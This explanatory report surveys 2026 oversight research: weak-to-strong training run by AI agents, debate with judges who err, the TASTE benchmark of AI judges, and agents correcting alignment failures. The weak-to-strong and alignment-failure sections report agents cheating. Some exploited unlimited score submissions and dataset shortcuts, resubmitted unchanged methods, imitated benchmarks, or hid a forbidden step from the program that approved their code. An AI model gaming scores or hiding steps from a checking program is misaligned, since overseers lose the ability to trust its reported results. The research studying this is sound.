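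In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents look for better methods. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods on pairs of chatbot responses, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, sharing their findings, and reached 0.97. The agents' 800 total hours of work cost about $18,000.

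One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.78, shows how a student can overrule its teacher. It estimates how reliable the weak label is on each kind of example, then combines that estimate with the strong model's own opinion. Suppose the strong model gives response A an 80 percent chance of being better, while the weak label favors B. If weak labels are right 60 percent of the time on such examples, the chance that A is better is:

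(0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.73

The method therefore trains mostly toward A. If weak labels are right 90 percent of the time, the chance that A is correct falls to 0.31, and the method favors B, the label's choice. If the strong model also favors B, the method favors B at any estimated label accuracy above 50 percent, so it keeps the errors that the label and the strong model share.

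The test pairs came from public preference datasets, so a PGR of 0.97 means nearly matching a student trained on those datasets' own labels, including whatever mistakes the labels contain. The agents could also submit unlimited sets of predictions, and they could learn something about the correct labels from each score. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that unlimited submissions made cheating worse, and that a limit helped only when it was as strict as about ten submissions over hundreds of hours.

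Some agents found shortcuts that had nothing to do with judging quality. In the math data, the most common answer to a problem was often the right one. In the programming data, an agent learned to group solutions by the model that wrote them and to use the fact that some models were right more often. The researchers had kept these two datasets out of the main search for this reason.

The best method carried over from the chatbot responses to math and programming, but a second one worked only on math. The researchers also tried a top-performing method, the one in the worked example, on Anthropic's production system with Claude Sonnet 4. It improved the result by half a point, which is within the range of chance. The strong model's preferences on that data were too weak to correct many labels, though the researchers suspect a better way of asking for those preferences would help.

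Weak-to-strong training also depends on what kind of mistakes the weak labeler makes. A small model's errors may be noise to a larger one. But language models train on an enormous amount of human writing, so they could learn a common human misconception as easily as the truth. Burns and colleagues acknowledged this gap between their experiment and the real problem.

### Debate when the judge makes mistakes

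In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides who is right. The person doesn't have to understand the whole argument. If one system claims that a long program is safe, the other has to name a part that isn't, and the dispute narrows until it depends on something a person can check, such as what a single line does.

In early experiments with people, debaters could win through ambiguous wording or through long arguments whose flaws were hard to find. UK AISI describes two proposed remedies. Cross-examination lets a debater question an earlier copy of its opponent, so the opponent can't later change what its words meant. Prover-estimator debate, a 2025 design, is backed by theoretical results about when it avoids the problem of hidden flaws, but it still needs testing with people.

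Neither remedy helps when the person answers the last, simple question wrongly. One version of debate tries to tolerate such mistakes. It assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, without assuming that anyone knows which ones. One debater, Alice, argues that a statement is true, and the other, Bob, argues that it is false. Bob gets an extra power:

1. He chooses a rule R that marks certain questions.
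2. Whenever the debate puts a marked question to the person, Bob can replace the answer with any other.
3. R can mark at most a fraction ε of the questions drawn from a chosen distribution, μ.

If both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that would still hold if the answers to any fraction ε of the questions were wrong.

Suppose ε is 1 percent and Alice has three separate arguments, each enough to prove her case. Each relies on a different set of questions that makes up 0.4 percent of μ. Bob can overrule two of the sets, which total 0.8 percent, but not all three, so Alice wins. With only two arguments she would lose, even if both were sound.

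The protocol is meant to ensure that no conclusion depends on the person's blind spot, though it rejects some true statements as a result. Unlike a search, it doesn't find the blind spot or reveal what is in it.

The rule R would be far too large to write out, so a frozen copy of Bob takes its place. The copy says whether it would overrule the answer to a given question, and it resets after each question so that it can't adapt. To check that the copy doesn't overrule too many answers, the developer tests it on questions drawn from μ. The sample has to be large enough, because a copy that overrules 3 percent of answers would still overrule none in a sample of 100 about 5 percent of the time.

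#### Which questions count?

The limit of ε on how often people are wrong means little until someone chooses μ, the distribution of questions it applies to. One option is the questions people normally face. People might be right about 99.9 percent of these and wrong only about a few strange ones, such as how two rare chemicals interact. But debaters trained to win may steer every debate toward the strange questions. People could then be wrong in most debates even though the assumption holds, so it would not make the debates safe.

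The other option is the set of questions that trained debaters put to people. Developers can observe these questions directly, while they may not know the full range of ordinary questions. But people have little experience with the debaters' questions, so there is less reason to believe that their error rate is low.

#### Can anyone measure the error rate?

Measuring ε requires the right answers, which the developer lacks. One substitute is to give a sample of the questions to a larger team with more expertise and more time. If the team overturns 12 of 1,000 answers, that suggests the original judges are wrong about roughly 1.2 percent of the questions. This estimate counts only the mistakes that the team recognizes, so the true rate could be much higher if the team shares the judges' misconceptions.

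Another reply is for the developer to raise ε until debate can no longer make progress on the work at hand, then lower it a little. This gives as much protection as possible while still letting debate make progress, but it doesn't establish that people err less often than ε.

Even a small ε could also give Bob too much power. He chooses his rule after seeing what the debate is about, and the questions about any one topic are usually a tiny share of all questions. In a debate about whether a drug damages the kidneys, he could mark every question about that drug. Alice would then lose however good her evidence was, unless she could argue from facts that have little to do with the drug. In the worked example, each of her arguments used 0.4 percent of all questions, far more than most real arguments would use.

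### Can an AI judge replace an expert?

A debate or a critic still needs someone to make the final judgment. If AI models could judge as well as experts, developers could get many more judgments, including on work that takes experts hours to assess. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can judge this well on proposals for AI safety research, which rarely have an answer key.

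Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 to 5 and stated their confidence. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Two pairs worked separately on each question, so one pair's scores could be used to check the other's.

At first the researchers hardly agreed at all. Baig and colleagues took each researcher's preferences between proposals written for the same question and measured how often the researchers in the other pair agreed:

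| Stated confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Discussion raised agreement only on judgments that a researcher held with strong confidence afterwards. Confidence was therefore informative here, unlike in the experiments where people grew surer of wrong answers, though this table measures agreement, not accuracy. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because someone had misread the proposal.

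The benchmark keeps only strong-confidence judgments made after discussion, and only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points. It also limits how often any one proposal appears. These filters left 92 pairs, on which researchers outside the original discussion agreed with the label an estimated 77 percent of the time. For many pairs, none of these researchers had scored both proposals, so the estimate compares scores from different people. On the 50 pairs where at least one of them had scored both, agreement was 83 percent.

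The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels 60 percent of the time. With 92 pairs, a judge who guesses would score between about 40 and 60 percent in 19 of 20 tests, so even this result is barely distinguishable from chance. Fable 5 improved from 48 to 60 percent with more computation, but most other models did not improve.

Models fell short partly because they gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question it was written for, though both they and the researchers were told not to focus on this. Fable 5 scored 69 percent on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it agreed with the researchers on only about a quarter of the other 18, whose proposals answered the same question. Hiding the question raised models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points. Swapping the order of two proposals also shifted some models' stated probabilities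 by as much as 25 points.

Readers on LessWrong raised two objections to *TASTE*. The first was that the models could not discuss their judgments, although the researchers' own agreement was no better than chance before they discussed theirs. One of the benchmark's creators accepted that it would be fairer to conclude that the models did worse than pairs of researchers who had talked. The second was that neither side had enough time. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and the models could not search the web.

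Models that do well at other work may still judge proposals poorly. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents at the time, but Baig and colleagues found that both scored near chance on *TASTE*.

These results don't settle which judge is better. Nobody carried out the proposals, so the labels record which ones the researchers preferred, not which would have succeeded. A model would get a perfect score by reproducing the researchers' shared misconceptions along with their good judgment, and would lose points for correctly disagreeing with them.

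### Failures that can be measured

AI systems have done much better where a measurement decides whether the work succeeded. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 try to correct ten kinds of failure in small open models. The failures included sycophancy, deception and answering confidently instead of admitting ignorance. For each one, five agents spent up to 48 hours proposing training methods, trying them and sharing their results.

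Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. A method's score on a benchmark was the percentage of the gap it closed between the original model and a perfect result, and its overall score was the geometric mean of these percentages. A method that closes 90 percent of the gap on three benchmarks and none on a fourth has an ordinary average of 68 percent but a geometric mean of zero, so the agents couldn't score well by fixing the failure on one benchmark and ignoring the others. A separate check rejected methods that damaged the model's general abilities.

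For all ten failures, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger, and usually to conversations in which another AI system tried to provoke the bad behavior. When the agents worked against only one benchmark, their methods did not generalize, so the variety of tests largely substituted for a knowledgeable judge.

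The study also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety. The ideas covered seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. For deception, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap, compared with 20 percent for the human researchers.

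The setup favored the agents. Each researcher had up to eight hours and submitted an idea without seeing how it performed, while the agents could revise their methods after every result. The agents' score is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. The geometric mean also penalizes first attempts heavily, because an idea that fails on one benchmark scores zero overall. Chen and colleagues therefore present the result as evidence that agents can supply promising methods for people to refine.

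Even here, the agents sometimes pursued the score instead of the goal. The researchers caught and excluded cheating in about 38 of 1,601 runs (2.4 percent). Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a luckier score. Others built training data to imitate the benchmark or hid a forbidden step from the program that approved their code. That program ran on the same model as the agents, so it could have missed tricks that the model doesn't classify as cheating, and the true rate could be higher.

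Sherburn (2026) found a similar advantage in *TasteVal*, where experimental results determine the score. A model designs a series of experiments on a fixed research problem, and a second AI agent carries them out. The score depends on how much computation the model needs to match the best of at least two human experts. Across eight tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 used computation 2.3 times as efficiently as the experts, with a margin of error from 1.15 to 4.37.

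*TasteVal* and *TASTE* measure different skills. A model in *TasteVal* can try an idea, see it fail and try another, and it doesn't have to decide which problem is worth solving. A judge in *TASTE* has to make that decision without seeing any results. Bowkis and colleagues worry most about this second kind of work.

Researchers could test whether the experts' preferences predict success by carrying out a sample of the *TASTE* proposals and comparing the results with the choices that people and models had made. The comparison would also show whether the models were right in some of the cases where they disagreed with the experts. This would work for proposals that take weeks to test. But many safety proposals concern AI systems that don't exist yet, and their results would arrive after the decision they were meant to inform.
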